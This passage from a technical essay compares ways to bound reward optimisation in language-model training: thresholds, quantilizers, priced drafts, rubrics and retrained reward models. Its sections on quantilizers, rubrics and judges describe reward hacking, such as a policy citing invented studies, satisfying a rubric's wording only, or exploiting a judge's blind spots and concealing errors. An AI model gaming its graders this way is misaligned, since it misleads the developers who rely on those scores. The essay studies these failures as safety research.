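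SITAlign was tested with helpfulness as the main score and a threshold for harmlessness. GPT-4 judged the responses, and SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of an earlier method that maximises a weighted mixture of scores. For the essay on cars, a user might set thresholds for accuracy and length and ask for the most persuasive essay that meets them. The search for persuasiveness would still have no natural end, because only the secondary scores have thresholds.

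The paper says choosing a threshold isn't particularly hard, and suggests using GPT-4's judgements or human feedback to do it. That may be true of harmlessness, but for writing, the meaning of a given score varies between graders and prompts. The paper acknowledges that acceptable levels vary between users and tasks, and gives this as a reason to apply thresholds when the model writes instead of building them into the model. A newspaper editor could then set a higher threshold than a teacher sets for a class.

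### Choosing at random from the top tenth

In *Quantilizers* (2016), AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed limiting the search itself. A quantilizer ranks the options that a trusted source would produce and picks one at random from the top fraction, such as the top 10%.

Suppose a reference model writes 1,000 drafts, and one of them gets the highest score by citing an invented study. An operator who keeps the highest-scoring draft will always choose that one. A 10% quantilizer chooses at random from the best 100 drafts, so it picks the dishonest one 1% of the time. A 1% quantilizer chooses from the best ten and picks it 10% of the time. In general, choosing at random from the top fraction q makes any draft at most 1/q times as likely as under the reference model. The expected harm therefore can't exceed 1/q times the reference model's, whatever mistakes the judge makes.

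This protection lowers quality when the judge's errors are harmless. In the earlier example, where quality and independent error had equal variance, the best-scoring of 1,000 drafts had an average quality of 2.3. Drafts from the top tenth would average only 1.2.

A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of drafts chooses in the same way as a satisficing operator if exactly 10% of drafts pass the operator's threshold. But on a hard prompt where only one draft in 10,000 passes, the operator keeps drawing and selects so strongly that the draft it accepts may have passed only because the judge badly overrated it. The quantilizer never selects more strongly than its fraction allows, but it may return a bad essay, because the top tenth of a bad set can still be bad.

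The guarantee also doesn't protect against common faults. If 20% of the reference model's drafts cite invented studies and the judge scores those drafts highly, every draft in the top tenth may cite them. Repeating the procedure weakens the guarantee further. If engineers trained a new reference model to imitate the top tenth and did this three times with the same judge, the result would match the top 0.1% of the original drafts.

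### Charging for another draft

A search has a natural end when each draft carries a penalty. Martin Weitzman derived the best stopping rule in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). For each untried option, the searcher calculates a threshold, which is how good the best result so far would have to be for the expected gain from trying that option to equal the penalty. The searcher tries the option with the highest threshold, and stops when the best result so far exceeds every remaining threshold.

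Suppose a new draft of the essay on cars is equally likely to be worth any amount from £0 to £100 to a client, and each draft costs £2 to produce and read. If the best draft so far is worth b pounds, the expected gain from one more is

(100 − b)² / 200

This equals £2 when b is £80, so the client should accept the first draft worth £80 or more. That takes five drafts on average, so the search costs £10, and the accepted draft averages £90. If drafts cost 50p, the threshold rises to £90 and the search takes ten drafts on average. If drafts cost nothing, the client should never stop. An operator who pays almost nothing for each sample and uses a reward model to score them is in roughly this position.

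Weitzman's rule also determines which draft to try first. Suppose a conventional draft is worth between £40 and £80, and an experimental one has a 20% chance of being worth £100 and is otherwise worth nothing. Each costs £2. The conventional draft averages £60 and the experimental one only £20, but their values under the rule are about £67 and £90. The client should try the experimental draft first, because if it fails, the conventional one is still available.

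Errors in the scores make a searcher draw too many or too few drafts. In the example with equal variances, only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. If another draft is worth drawing only when it is expected to add at least 0.05 units of quality, someone who takes the scores at face value will draw about 13 drafts on average, when seven would be best. The rule also assumes that the searcher knows how good new drafts tend to be and that each is independent of the last. Revisions build on one another, so Hammar and Alpcan's proposal to weigh a revision's expected benefit against the resources it uses needs a separate estimate of how much the next round will help.

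### Rubrics with a full mark

A rubric with a finite list of criteria has a maximum score, as an arithmetic problem does. Weng and colleagues had GPT-5 write a rubric for each of about 13,000 prompts before training began. Another language model then marked each criterion in a draft as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and a weighted average of these marks gave the rubric score. The total reward also included an overall mark out of ten. If a prompt set limits that a program could check, the reward also included the share of those limits that the draft met.

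For the essay on cars, a rubric might give a weight of 3 to considering both sides, 2 to citing evidence and 1 to discussing disabled residents. A draft that gets half credit for evidence and full credit for the other two scores 5/6, or 0.83. If the total is the average of this score, an overall mark of 7 out of 10 and full credit for staying within the word limit, the draft gets 0.84.

Training on these rewards raised Qwen3-4B's score on a creative-writing benchmark from 59.4 to 79.8. The score of a stronger model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rose only from 80.4 to 83.3. Language models score that benchmark, so readers may not see the same gains.

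A rubric's top mark is a stopping point in sense 1, because drafts with full marks tie. But a policy can learn to satisfy a rubric's wording without serving its purpose. For example, one sentence saying that disabled residents matter might earn the mark for discussing them. Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey of reward hacking lists rubric grading among the settings where a policy can exploit a judge's blind spots, comply selectively or conceal errors. Motwani and colleagues' short-fiction policy came close to full marks, but its win rate did not consistently improve. In Meta's experiment with expert-based rubrics, training on one rubric made the writing score worse on another.

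Adding a criterion for each newly discovered trick doesn't always work, because the way marks combine can matter as much as the criteria. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response full of unsupported statistics. If a rubric has ten equal criteria and the engineers add an eleventh for supported claims, a response that fails only the new one still scores 0.91. A separate penalty that takes off half the marks for invented evidence would remove the incentive to use the trick.

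Researchers also tend to treat a full mark as a fault in the rubric. Weng and colleagues designed their rubric to favour criteria that distinguish even between acceptable responses, so that superficial compliance wouldn't earn full marks. *EvoRS* counts scores that cluster near the top as a failure, because they no longer give the policy anything to learn from. Both approaches are reasonable, since a policy can reach full marks with mediocre writing. But a developer who makes the rubric harder whenever the policy masters it removes the stopping point the rubric supplied.

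### Retraining the judge

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's writing moves away from the examples it learned from. Engineers can collect comparisons of the policy's current outputs, retrain the reward model and continue training the policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this cycle, known as iterated RLHF.

Retraining can find a true stopping point for one feature. In the earlier example about length, quality peaked at 800 words, but the reward model had learned from shorter essays that longer was always better. Once the policy was writing 1,200 to 1,600 words, labellers who compared those essays would prefer the shorter ones. A reward model trained on both the old and new comparisons could learn where the peak lies. If it were trained only on the new ones, it might learn that shorter is always better, and the policy's essays would shrink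 below 800 words. But even with both sets, the policy could then increase its reward through some other feature that neither set covered. The engineers would need another round of retraining, and the procedure gives them no way to tell which round is the last.

New human comparisons are slow to collect, so some researchers update the reward model without them. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model access to the policy's internal states and retrain a small part of the reward model after every training step. For each prompt, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses become the winner and loser in a new comparison. The method raised the win rate on a benchmark of chatbot answers by 5.2% to 8.0%.

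In these comparisons, the winner is whichever response the reward model scores highest. If it ranks padded essays highest, retraining can reinforce that mistake. Huang and colleagues also noticed that late in training, reward models gave nearly identical scores to the responses in a group, and they added a term to the retraining that spreads the scores apart. If the responses are about equally good, this term gives the policy score differences to optimise for that don't reflect quality.

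*EvoRS* revises the whole marking system every five training steps. A language model examines recent outputs and their marks, diagnoses a weakness and proposes several changes to the criteria, the marking method or the way marks combine. The system then re-marks the same outputs under each proposal and adopts a change only if it fixes the weakness without disturbing sound marks. The trained policies beat the one they started from by 2.1 points on writing and 4.8 on role-play. All three automatic judges also rated them above policies trained with four other ways of constructing rewards.

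According to the survey of reward hacking, a judge and a policy that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Three judges that agree don't rule this out, since they may all have the same blind spots. Human readers who take no part in the retraining could check for these blind spots.

### The remedies compared

The numbers in the table refer to the four senses of stopping: updates that shrink to zero (1), an optimum of the objective (2), a peak in true quality (3), and a finished draft during revision (4).

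| Remedy | Sense of stopping | Human input needed | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting on fresh ratings | 3 | Ratings throughout training | Noise ends the run early, and misled readers end it late |
| Constrained training | 2, placed at 3 | Quality measurements to find the targets | Slightly wrong targets lower quality |
| Bounded reward | 1, gradually | Comparisons and a suitable reference draft | GRPO's division restores the updates |
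| Threshold | 1 in training, 4 in revision | A decision about what is acceptable | Drafts can pass through the judge's errors |
| Quantilizer | 2, as a fixed distribution | A trusted source of drafts and a chosen fraction | No protection against common faults |
| Price per draft | 4 | The value of a draft and the cost of another | Inflated scores prolong the search |
| Rubric | 1, at full marks | Criteria that capture the purpose | The policy satisfies only the wording |
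| Retrained judge | 3, postponed | New comparisons in each round | No round is the last |

In the rows for sense 4, an operator or a program ends the revision, but the model may still suggest changes if someone asks.

Engineers can combine these methods. For example, if they use a sigmoid reward and don't divide by the standard deviation, they could wait until the training reward levels off before asking for human ratings. Three checks of 200 comparisons each around the plateau would take 600 judgements instead of the 2,000 needed for ten checks.
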